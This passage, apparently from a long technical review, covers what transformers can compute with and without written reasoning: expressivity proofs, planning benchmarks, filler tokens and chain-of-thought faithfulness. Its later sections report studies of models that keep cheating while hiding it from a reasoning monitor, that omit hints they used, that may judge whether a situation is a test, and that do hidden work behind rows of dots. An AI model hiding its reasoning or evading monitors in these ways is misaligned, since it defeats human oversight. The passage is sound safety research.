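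Attention computes averages rather than sums, so at token i the network gets the head position divided by i, a divisor that changes with every token. To cancel this division, Merrill and Sabharwal turn a position x into the list (x, 1, −x, −1) and scale it to length 1. When the network multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds up the results, it gets exactly 1 if the positions are equal and less than 1 if they aren't. For positions 3 and 4 the result is 0.997. For positions 1,000 and 1,001 it is about five parts in ten trillion below 1, a difference too small for a 32-bit number to represent. The proof allows the precision to grow with the length of the text, but real models use 16 bits or fewer.

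Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, fix this. Their network encodes positions in binary, so nearly all its activations are −1, 0 or 1. It uses the same softmax attention as real models, but the number of layers and their width have to grow with the logarithm of the running time. They calculate that the usual 16-bit rounding would cause no problems until the context reached about 10³⁸ tokens.

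Unless "memory" is defined as weight change, these proofs refute premise 2 of the amnesia argument, that a system remembers an event only if the event changed its weights. The counter at step 6 depends on what happened at step 3, even though the weights are the same at both steps.

### Universality and what it says about planning

A universal Turing machine can carry out any algorithm whose description is written on its tape. The proofs above construct special weights by hand. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) asked whether a model already in use, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, could also carry out any algorithm this way.

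Schuurmans and colleagues used an older formalism called a Lag system, which consists of rules for rewriting a string. Under the rule "ab → c", the system matches the first two symbols, deletes the first and adds c at the end, so abba becomes bbac. They translated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols into a Lag system with 2,027 rules. They then found a single system prompt (standing instructions that come before the input) with which Gemini applied every rule correctly. At each step the model receives only the prompt and two symbols, so the 2,027 correct answers cover every situation that can arise, however long the computation runs.

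This requires an unusual form of decoding. The string can be far longer than the context window, so software slides the window along it and adds each new symbol at the far end of the string, not right after the text the model has read. The proof also requires that the same input always give the same output. Commercial servers don't guarantee that, as the Thinking Machines essay on batching explained, and a single wrong symbol can make everything after it wrong.

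In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (January 2026), Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans cut the system to 1,857 rules and found a prompt with which Meta's Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct applied all of them. They also tested untrained networks with random weights. They kept these weights frozen and trained only a codebook that translates symbols into the network's input and its output back into symbols. Above a certain size, which differed between designs, these networks also applied all 1,857 rules, whether they were recurrent or attention-based.

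The codebook is partly responsible for the result, since training tuned it on those same rules. But it encodes each symbol separately, so the random network has to combine the two symbols.

Universality doesn't show that a language model can plan, even though planning is a kind of computation and a universal system can carry out any computation. The random networks are as universal as Llama 4, yet they produce gibberish without the codebook. A universal machine plans only if someone gives it a planning program, and then much of the credit belongs to the programmer. Whether a model can make a plan from an ordinary request depends on what training put into the weights.

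Lewandowski and colleagues accept much of this, and say that training improves a model's "programmability", the ease of finding a prompt that gets the behaviour you want. But they conclude that the failures at planning and reasoning reported in the literature can't be due to inherent computational limits. That conclusion is too strong, because the model is universal only when it has unlimited decoding. When the same model is asked for an immediate answer, it still has a fixed number of layers, so the TC0 limit applies.

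Universality does count against the claim that frozen weights prevent a model from following long procedures. If random frozen weights can take part in any computation, then freezing the weights does not in itself stop a model from planning.

### Replacing the history with a summary

In the proofs so far, the model keeps every token it has written, so it needs a context of at least a million tokens to simulate a machine for a million steps. Most of that record is useless. In the counter, for example, nothing after step 3 depends on the 1 that step 1 put in cell 0, because step 2 overwrote it.

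Brösamle and Eckstein analyse models that write a stretch of reasoning, summarise it, delete everything but the summary and continue from there. They prove that such a model can simulate any Turing machine with a context proportional to the space the machine uses (the number of tape cells, including those that hold the input), however long the machine runs. For example, a binary counter with 20 cells goes through 1,048,576 values before it is full. An ordinary chain of thought would keep a record of every step, but a summary needs only the 20 digits, the machine's state and the position of its head.

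The model has to summarise at the right rate. A summary takes about as many tokens as there are cells in use, so a model that summarised after every step would spend nearly all its time copying, and one that waited too long would fill its context. If the stretches between summaries are about as long as the summaries themselves, the total number of tokens written stays proportional to the number of machine steps. The network can also be smaller, because its size now has to grow with the logarithm of the space rather than the time.

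This result is more useful than universality for a system that works on a long task, because it specifies how much memory the task requires. The model needs enough memory to describe the current situation completely, which is very little for some tasks and as much as the whole history for others. However, the theorem assumes a perfect summary. We know what that summary must contain for a Turing machine but not for a half-finished software project, so compaction, the practical version of this method, relies on guesses about what to keep.

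### How much can happen between written tokens

Long serial computations have to pass through written tokens, so people who read those tokens can follow some of the work. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed opaque serial depth as a measure of how much a model can compute without readers seeing it. It is the length of the longest computation that doesn't pass through an interpretable intermediate step. In an ordinary language model, the tokens count as interpretable and the activations don't, so the measure covers one forward pass.

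To get a number, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the network as a circuit in which each gate does one simple operation on at most two numbers. Adding 4,096 numbers then takes 12 steps, since the circuit can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. The official definition uses the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody knows how to find that circuit, so the researchers calculate the depth of one particular circuit, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth.

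For Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, the bounds at the maximum text length are 4,490 for the model with 1 billion weights, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. The bounds depend very little on text length. For the largest model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds 20 steps. Each step is an arithmetic operation, such as one addition or one multiplication, so a bound of 11,662 doesn't mean that the model can carry out 11,662 steps of reasoning in a row before it writes a word.

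A Markov decision process is a standard model of choosing a series of actions whose results depend partly on chance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result that, under widely held assumptions, no shallow circuit can find the best plan for every such process. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning in a single forward pass. The 1987 result concerns worst cases of growing size, so it does not rule out short plans, or plans that appeared often in the network's training data.

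Other designs would allow greater opaque depth. In a recurrent network, hidden activations pass from each token to the next without going through the text, so the opaque depth grows with the length of the text. Continuous latent chain of thought, a proposed design, feeds the final activations back in as input in place of a token. If people can't interpret those activations, the opaque depth grows with the number of hidden steps multiplied by the number of layers. If a model can also read, process and write back activations stored between conversations, the network's size doesn't limit the opaque depth.

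All of this depends on what counts as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that to the user, and warn that heavy training on hard problems could make a chain of thought less readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, offer a more specific rule, which first appeared on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in September 2026. Under their rule, a written token counts as a break in the opaque path if

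- the model first learned to produce such tokens by imitating text or other media that people can understand,
- nobody has since added outputs without a human meaning,
- nobody has altered the model so that it reads the tokens as some other kind of data.

They allow circuits of up to 10²⁶ gates and call the result NLS depth, short for "Natural-Language-rooted node"-Separated depth. A developer can calculate it from the model's design and training plan before training starts. Across models with published weights, Sheffield and colleagues find that it mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. OpenAI's chief scientist similarly said that the depth of computation in Astra, the company's newest flagship, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

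The rule is easy to apply because it ignores what ordinary training does to the text. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that the NLS depth would stay the same if reinforcement learning turned a model's chain of thought into private shorthand. A low NLS depth therefore limits how much serial work a model can do between tokens, but doesn't guarantee that anyone can read the tokens.

### Training, errors and finite contexts

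If a theorem proves that no transformer can do a task, it applies to every trained model that fits its assumptions, whatever the model's weights. A proof that some transformer can do the task shows only that suitable weights exist. Training might never find them, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out about their own constructions.

Brösamle and Eckstein tested this with Sudoku. They trained small transformers to imitate a standard search algorithm, which fills in a digit, works out the consequences and backtracks when it gets stuck. A six-layer model that summarised every 512 tokens or so learned the algorithm well. A model of the same size that kept its whole history was trained on puzzles that took up to 16,384 tokens, and it did badly on the longer ones. Adding two layers fixed this, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference.

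A larger summarising model, trained only on puzzles that took up to 4,096 tokens, solved 99.96 percent of a random test sample. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles, which take between one and nine million tokens each. So training can produce weights that let a model carry out a very long procedure by summarising. But the training data spelled out every step of the search, and the state of a Sudoku search fits in a short summary. It's much less clear that a model would discover such a procedure on its own.

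The hardest puzzles also show how accurate each step has to be. Suppose that any wrong token ruins the solution and errors are independent. To succeed 92 percent of the time over a million tokens, a model can make only about one error per 12 million tokens. With one error per thousand tokens, it would get through a thousand tokens 37 percent of the time, and through ten thousand about once in 22,000 attempts. Theorems about simulation assume no errors. This calculation leaves out the fact that real models can sometimes notice a mistake and go back.

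A universal machine needs unlimited memory, and a context window is finite. A model that always picks the most probable token and sees only its last N tokens has a finite number of possible contexts, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself. The number is so large that this rarely matters. The length of the written working becomes a problem sooner. Merrill and Sabharwal's general method for checking whether one point in a network of one-way streets can be reached from another takes about n² written steps for a description of n tokens, so a description of a thousand tokens needs about a million tokens of working. A model that can write to files can store more than the window holds, up to the limit of disk space, but it then has to find the right file again.

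## Experiments that take away the written reasoning

The limits on a single forward pass come from theorems about inputs of unlimited length, so we can't use them to work out how hard an ordinary question can be before a trained model has to write out intermediate steps. Some researchers have tested this by making models answer immediately. Others let a model write its reasoning and then cut or change the text to see whether the answer depends on it.

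### How far models get without writing

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to keep the models from writing any reasoning before the answer, a condition called "No-CoT", or no chain of thought. For each question, they estimated how long a person would need with pencil, paper and a calculator. They then fitted a curve of success rate against the logarithm of that time to find the time at which a model's success rate is 50%.

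This 50 percent time horizon is about three minutes for GPT-5.5. The horizon has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. An earlier study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks in which agents may write out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues say that the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

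They also measured difficulty in tokens. A small reasoning model, o3-mini, attempted each question eight times, and the researchers counted the reasoning tokens in its shortest successful attempt. On this scale GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about 1,500 tokens, which means that without writing any reasoning it correctly answers about half of the questions that take o3-mini 1,500 tokens. The token horizon doubles every 437 days.

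The human times are the weakest part of the study. The team had measured times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. With only the measured times, the doubling time is almost the same, at 349 days, but the confidence interval runs from 166 to 1,883 days. A question that takes a person three minutes also may not require much reasoning inside the network. The person may spend most of that time trying to remember a formula that the network retrieves in a few layers, and Ward and colleagues say that some of their questions test factual recall.

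If the trend continues, the horizon will reach about 25 minutes by 2030. The main analysis includes only one benchmark whose questions take people more than half an hour, so tracking the trend that far will require longer questions.

Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not enough for a complex long-term scheme. This applies to a single answer, but an agent can continue from one answer to the next.

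### Why a row of dots can help

Ward and colleagues built on work by Ryan Greenblatt, who found that some models answer better if meaningless tokens come between the question and the answer. Adding 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts from 18 to 34 percent. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tried rows of dots and found no benefit in the models of that time.

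In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two models with published weights and looked at their activations to find out why filler helps. The table shows percent accuracy without and with filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54 → 72 | – |
| Sum of two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
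| Letter of a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Chain of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Dots, numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well, and better than scrambled sequences. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition.

In the tungsten example, the model has to retrieve 74 and 6 and add them before it produces the answer. Without filler, it can do this only at the last tokens of the prompt. Filler lets the layers at each dot do part of the computation, and later tokens read the results through the key-value cache. Brauer and colleagues checked this with a logit lens, which applies the network's output stage to a token's row at an earlier layer to show which token would score highest. The first number appeared at the early dots, the second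 at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum didn't.

They also took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the cached keys and values at 100 dots from the first question's run into the second's. In the second run, the answer to the first question rose from about 96th among the possible next tokens to 11th, and the model gave it as its answer 13 percent of the time. The content of the dots therefore clearly affects the answer, though the swap probably fell short in the other cases because the model still had access to the second question.

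Filler doesn't allow a longer chain of dependent steps, because the dots are the same whatever the network computed before them. They only add room for parallel work. This fits Brauer and colleagues' findings in the equation task, where the intermediate results formed across the layers in the same order as without filler, but were spread over more tokens.

Filler before the question didn't help, which makes sense because tokens attend only to earlier tokens, so a dot there can't attend to the question. For the same reason, repeating the question should help, because every token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy, while the early words of a single copy are processed without access to the later ones.

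### Chaining many small steps

A model can fail at a long task because it chose bad steps or because it slipped while carrying out good ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured only the slips by giving models the plan. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. The model then gets a list of words and has to look up each number and add it to a running total, a step Sinha and colleagues call retrieve-then-compose. If "apple" is 17 and "chair" is −5, the list "apple, chair" gives 12.

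Researchers measured the longest list of words whose values a model could add up in one go with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed only about six words. DeepSeek-R1, the version of V3 trained to reason in writing, managed more than 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

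The theorems about fixed depth don't explain why V3 fails so early, because a shallow circuit can add a long list of numbers in parallel. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their task is parallelisable. So V3's failure at the seventh word probably comes from the weights it learned in training, and a differently trained network of the same depth might do better.

### Errors over a long task

As in the Sudoku calculation, suppose that errors are independent and that one error ruins the task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets t steps in a row right with probability pᵗ. To find the length H at which the success rate has fallen to s, set pᴴ = s and take logarithms of both sides:

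H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50 percent success | Steps at 80 percent success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | about 2 |
| 99% | about 69 | about 22 |
| 99.9% | about 693 | about 223 |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 | about 2,231 |

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is almost exactly −(1 − p), so the 50 percent horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. A model that makes a tenth as many errors can do tasks ten times as long. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon of 2,176 steps corresponds to one uncorrected error in about 9,750 steps.

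In a 2023 talk, Yann LeCun made similar assumptions and called models of this kind "doomed" because small errors add up over a long text. Sinha and colleagues are more optimistic, using the same formula to show that raising single-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent makes the horizon ten times longer, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps.

Real models don't have a constant error rate. In another version of the task, Sinha and colleagues gave the model one word per turn and had it reply with the new total, without reasoning. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it was more likely than not to have made a mistake. A constant accuracy of 95.5 percent per turn would produce the same result, but the model started above that, so its accuracy must have dropped.

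Part of the reason is that models make more errors after they have made some. The researchers showed this by rewriting the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion weights were still almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier totals were correct, so the length of the conversation barely affected them, but they also got worse when the context contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suspect that it comes from training a network to continue text in the most likely way, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. The effect is also evidence against the claim that a deployed model has no memory of what it has done.

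Qwen3 models with thinking turned on didn't show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. Training with rewards for correct answers may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting the history also helped models that don't think before answering.

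The formula also assumes that a model never repairs a mistake. Futuhi and Sturtevant prove a result that allows for repair. Let ε be the chance of going wrong at a step when everything has been right so far, and c the chance of recovering at a step after going wrong. If w is the long-run share of time spent in error, the flow into error, (1 − w)ε, has to equal the flow out, wc, which gives

w = ε / (c + ε)

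With ε at 1 percent and no recovery, the model is certain to fail eventually. A 20 percent chance of recovery at each step keeps it in error only about 5 percent of the time, however long the task is. In the theorem, c is the highest possible chance of recovery, so the result is a minimum failure rate.

According to a second part of the theorem, models that keep their whole history almost always fail in the end, because irrelevant text accumulates until the model is guessing at random. But its conditions require the chance of recovery to be no more than one divided by the size of the vocabulary, or about one in 128,000 for Llama-3-70B. That limit is much too low for current models, which often find and fix their own errors.

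von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, report scores on a test that asks for the first wrong step in a piece of reasoning. On problems about tracking shuffled objects, GPT-4 found it 62 percent of the time and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did so 92 percent of the time. On problems about sorting words, o3 managed only 64 percent, though this was still well above GPT-4's 35.

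### Making a plan

A model that can carry out a given plan may still be unable to make one. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati (2024) argued that language models can neither plan by themselves nor check plans. He called them "n-gram models on steroids"; n-gram models are older programs that predict the next word from the few words before it. He proposed using language models to suggest plans and separate, reliable software to check them.

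Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested later models on 360 new problems modelled on those of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The problems cover eight domains, including stacking blocks, running elevators and delivering goods. Each problem formally describes the starting position, the goal and the allowed actions. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. A second version of the problems replaced all meaningful names, such as "drive" and "truck", with random strings, so the models could not use the words' meanings. Scorpion Maidu and LAMA in the table are classical planners, which search through possible actions by fixed rules and are unaffected by the change of names.

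| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The models might have seen similar problems in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, despite the random names. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved 134 problems with random names and 141 with ordinary ones, so recognition can't explain most of its success. The classical planners needed far less computing power, running on a single processor core for at most 30 minutes per problem.

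Some models score close to the maximum on PlanBench, an older and easier test. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97 percent on four of its problem sets without help. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own but solved every problem in three of the sets when it worked within a planning framework. These results support Kambhampati's advice to give models outside help, but not his claim that they can't plan without it.

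Evidence on whether models find the shortest plan is less clear. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro block-stacking problems with up to 220 blocks to collect from different towers. They report that every valid plan it found was as short as possible. But they also report a success rate of about 58 percent and say that the model solved only 21 percent of the problems optimally, which contradicts that claim. When two of the blocks to collect were in the same tower, the success rate stayed the same, the optimal share fell to 10 percent, and valid plans were typically 25 to 35 percent longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues take this to mean that the model has learned a strategy for independent subproblems and falls back on a cruder one when the subproblems interact.

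Models did far worse on the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame until they are in order. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave four models 50 random puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30 percent when the prompt demonstrated a search method, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one puzzle. The researchers then allowed three more attempts from the last valid position, pointed out the error and gave the length of the shortest solution. With this help, GPT-5-Thinking solved 68 percent.

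In the last experiment, each model chose one move at a time from a list of legal moves, and software updated the board. No model solved any puzzle. A run ended as soon as a position repeated, which happened in every GPT-5-Thinking run. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models are bad at planning, since they failed even when they were given the legal moves.

However, this experiment also took away the model's record of its plan. Each move was a new query that showed only the board, the legal moves and the previous move. If the model worked out a route to the goal before one move, it no longer had that route at the next. Suppose it first finds a route that begins by sliding tile 5 left, and at the next query finds another that begins by sliding it back. Both routes may lead to the goal, but a system that keeps switching between them never gets there. The query showed the previous move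 and the instructions said not to repeat positions, so poor choices by the model are part of the explanation. But even a good planner would have the same problem if it lost its notes after every move. Someone could separate the two explanations by running the test again and passing the model's notes from each move to the next.

The lost record can't explain the 30 percent score, because the model wrote out the whole solution at once in that test. The difference from the competition problems probably comes from how much search a puzzle needs. GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem, but such plans can repeat a simple routine many times. The 8-puzzle never needs more than 31 moves, but putting one tile in place often means disturbing others. Models also did relatively badly on Sokoban, a box-pushing game where a wrong push can be impossible to undo. GPT-5 and Gemini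 3.1 Pro each solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

Kambhampati's claim that language models can't plan is therefore out of date as a general statement. His argument for checking their plans still holds, because no model is guaranteed to produce a valid one, and Corrêa and colleagues used a program to reject the invalid plans.

### Whether the written text does the work

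The models that plan well write a lot before they answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. That doesn't prove it needed all that text, since a model's answer might be fixed early and the reasoning it writes afterward might not change it.

A simple test is to cut off the reasoning partway and ask for the answer. If the model already gives the answer it would have given at the end, the rest of the text didn't change it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses a test like this. It also discusses "performative" reasoning, which researchers measure by comparing two predictions of the answer from the same point in the text. One comes from a monitor given only the text, and the other comes either from cutting off the reasoning or from a small program that reads the model's activations. If the second is more accurate, the model has got further towards its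 answer than its text shows.

Researchers also edit the reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues took correct solutions from nine models with published weights and changed them at five points, from a tenth to nine tenths of the way through. Depending on the test, they inserted random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a false mathematical fact, a wrong step or the start of an unrelated argument. The model then continued from each edit eight times. In most cases, more than half of its answers were right, especially for larger models and later edits.

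The text still matters. After irrelevant or misleading insertions, the models sometimes wrote more than three times as much as before, apparently because they were redoing some of the work. Recovery often began with expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning, these expressions became rarer and accuracy fell, even though the content was supposed to stay the same.

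*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a stricter test that prevents such repairs. It corrupts one step, for example by changing the result of a calculation, and deletes everything after it. If the answer changes, the model depended on that step. A model that can correct the error when it continues writing may still change its answer in this test.

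The clearest evidence that written reasoning can control an answer comes from Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three models 50 questions that called for a list with a predictable item, such as Albert Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The expected item appeared in more than 99 percent of lists. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that told it to leave that item out, for either a mild reason or an extreme one, such as hatred of humans. With an extreme reason, the item remained in 26 percent of DeepSeek-R1's lists and in about 8 percent of those from two Qwen3 models.

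Hao and colleagues then asked the models why the item was missing. When the inserted sentence gave an extreme reason, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned that sentence in 5 percent of its answers, Qwen3-235B in 18 percent and Qwen3-8B in 1 percent. Otherwise the models usually gave an unrelated explanation, such as wanting to cover a variety of fields. When the inserted reason was mild, the rates were 35, 71 and 14 percent.

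These rates are too low because the researchers asked the question after each of the 30,000 answers, including lists that did contain the item. After a mild reason, DeepSeek-R1 left the item out of only 56 percent of its lists, so its rate among those lists could be as high as 63 percent. After an extreme reason, the same correction gives at most 7 percent, so the main finding still holds. It is also odd to expect a model to report a sentence that someone else inserted as its own motive.

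In ordinary use, there is a further reason to distrust such explanations, because some chat software deletes old reasoning before the next turn and a model can't report text that is no longer in its context. In at least some of Hao and colleagues' runs, the reasoning was still in context, since one answer describes the inserted instruction and its angry tone.

Earlier studies looked at what models leave out of their written reasoning. Brauer and colleagues summarise one by Chen and colleagues, who put hints into prompts and measured how often reasoning models that used a hint mentioned it. The rate was often below 20 percent, though it was much higher in some settings. Baker and colleagues trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning and penalised signs of cheating. Under strong pressure, the model could keep cheating without revealing it in its reasoning.

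A model can fairly easily leave a hint out of its written reasoning, because following the hint takes very little computation. Emmons and colleagues argue that when a task requires chain of thought, models struggle to evade a monitor without considerable help. If they are right, a monitor is more likely to catch a plan with hundreds of dependent steps than a single bad decision, unless training has made the written reasoning less informative.

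The transcript may show none of the work that a model does in a single pass. When Brauer and colleagues told a newer model, Kimi K2.5, not to reason in words and showed it examples with filler, it wrote filler itself in 71 percent of attempts. When it wrote 25 dots, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29 to 39 percent. A reader of the transcript would see only the dots. With access to the activations, Brauer and colleagues could recover the hidden intermediate values in 82 to 94 percent of cases across the tasks they gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, without training a decoder or knowing the right answers.

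## Studies of plans held in the network's activations

The hidden values that Brauer and colleagues recovered from the activations were steps towards an answer the model was about to give. A plan inside the network would need to represent something further ahead, such as the last word of a sentence the model has only begun, and affect the words in between. Researchers call this latent planning. Much of the evidence comes from poems in which the last word of a line has to rhyme with a word in the line before.

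### Reading activations and changing them

Many of these studies use a probe, a small program that researchers train to predict some fact from a model's activations. Suppose a model has completed 1,000 couplets. We save the activations from the end of each first line and train the probe to predict the last word of the second line from them. If the probe also does well on new couplets, the activations contained information about that word.

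The simplest probes are linear. They multiply the row h by a matrix W, add a fixed list of numbers b, and turn the resulting scores into probabilities:

prediction = softmax(W h + b)

A more complicated probe might work out the answer by itself, which would tell us little about the model.

Finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, but writing the sequence takes no planning. Attention may also copy information about a rhyme to a token where no later computation uses it.

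Researchers test what information a model uses by changing its activations and checking whether the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy the activations at one token and one layer from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. Suppose the first line of a poem ends in "fright" in the first prompt and "fear" in the second. If the patched model starts to rhyme with "fear", the copied activations contained information about the rhyme that affected the output.

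Steering means adding numbers to a row instead of replacing it. A common choice is a multiple of the difference between two averages:

v = α × (average row for lines that rhyme with "light" − average row for lines that rhyme with "sing")

Here α sets the strength. Researchers can also steer with features. They train a second network, such as a transcoder, to reproduce part of a layer's output using a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given input. Each number is a feature that ideally responds to a single concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. They can then set the feature to zero or multiply it by a constant.

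Interventions can also mislead, because a strong one may cause an effect that never occurs in an ordinary run. Removing an effect by suppressing a representation is therefore better evidence of the model's normal behaviour than creating the effect by adding a representation.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Activations can contain information about later tokens even if the network did nothing to prepare for them. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for this information. Under pre-caching, the network computes some results at a token that are useless there but will help later. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, it computes only what helps with the next token, and the same results happen to be useful for later tokens.

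Training can produce pre-caching because the error at a later token depends partly on what the network computed earlier. Write ℓ_j for the error at token j, and θ_i for the weights as the network uses them at token i. Training adjusts the weights according to

Σ_i Σ_(j ≥ i) ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i

The terms with j = i reward work that helps immediately, and those with j > i reward work that helps later. Wu and colleagues drop the terms with j > i in what they call myopic training. A myopic network can still read its earlier activations, but its training does not reward it for preparing them for later use. The myopia gap, which is how much higher a myopic network's error is than an ordinary network's, measures how much pre-caching helps.

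The first experiment used a made-up task that calls for pre-caching. At each position, a two-layer network receives a random number x and either a 0 or a 1. It has to return x if it gets a 0, and the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers if it gets a 1. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, so it does better to compute one at each position and store it, even though it isn't needed until later.

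Ordinary networks learned to do this with errors between 0.003 and 0.096, while myopic networks had errors between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. Linear probes found the sine of the current number in the ordinary networks' activations after the first layer. The probes couldn't have computed the sine themselves, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relationship. The networks stored the sines even when a 1 came up only once in a hundred positions and they never needed about 90 percent of what they stored.

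Wu and colleagues got a different result on ordinary text, where they trained networks with the design of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) from scratch. The normally trained network had an error of 3.28, the myopic one 3.40, and one that couldn't see any earlier tokens 5.33. Seeing earlier tokens therefore reduced the error by 2.05. The myopic network achieved 94 percent of that reduction, so breadcrumbs explain nearly all of it at this size.

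The gap grew with model size in the Pythia series, which they tested from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. Their dataset was too small to train the larger models from scratch, so they started from published versions that had already gone through ordinary training. Part of the gap may therefore come from the switch in training method, if larger models had more to unlearn.

Pre-caching also falls short of planning, because the network in the sine task prepares for a request that may never come but doesn't select an outcome and work towards it. Pre-caching may still explain the benefit of filler tokens, such as the dots that improved DeepSeek V3's arithmetic. In an experiment on multiplication, Wu and colleagues found signs that networks rely on pre-caching when they compute at filler tokens.

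### The rabbit and the habit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found much stronger evidence of a plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, six tokens before the model wrote "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected the word "green", the model used it in place of a correct rhyme.

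This looks like planning because suppressing the features changed both the last word and the words that set it up. "Like a starving" leads up to "rabbit", while "a powerful" leads up to "habit". *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes forward planning, which creates a representation of the later word, from backward planning, which uses that representation to choose the words leading up to it.

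Lindsey and colleagues' evidence consists of a few examples from one model. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic hasn't published the model's weights. Training the kind of transcoder Lindsey's team used also takes days on an expensive chip, even for a model of modest size. Later studies have used models with published weights, and often methods that need less computation.

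### Rhyming without a plan

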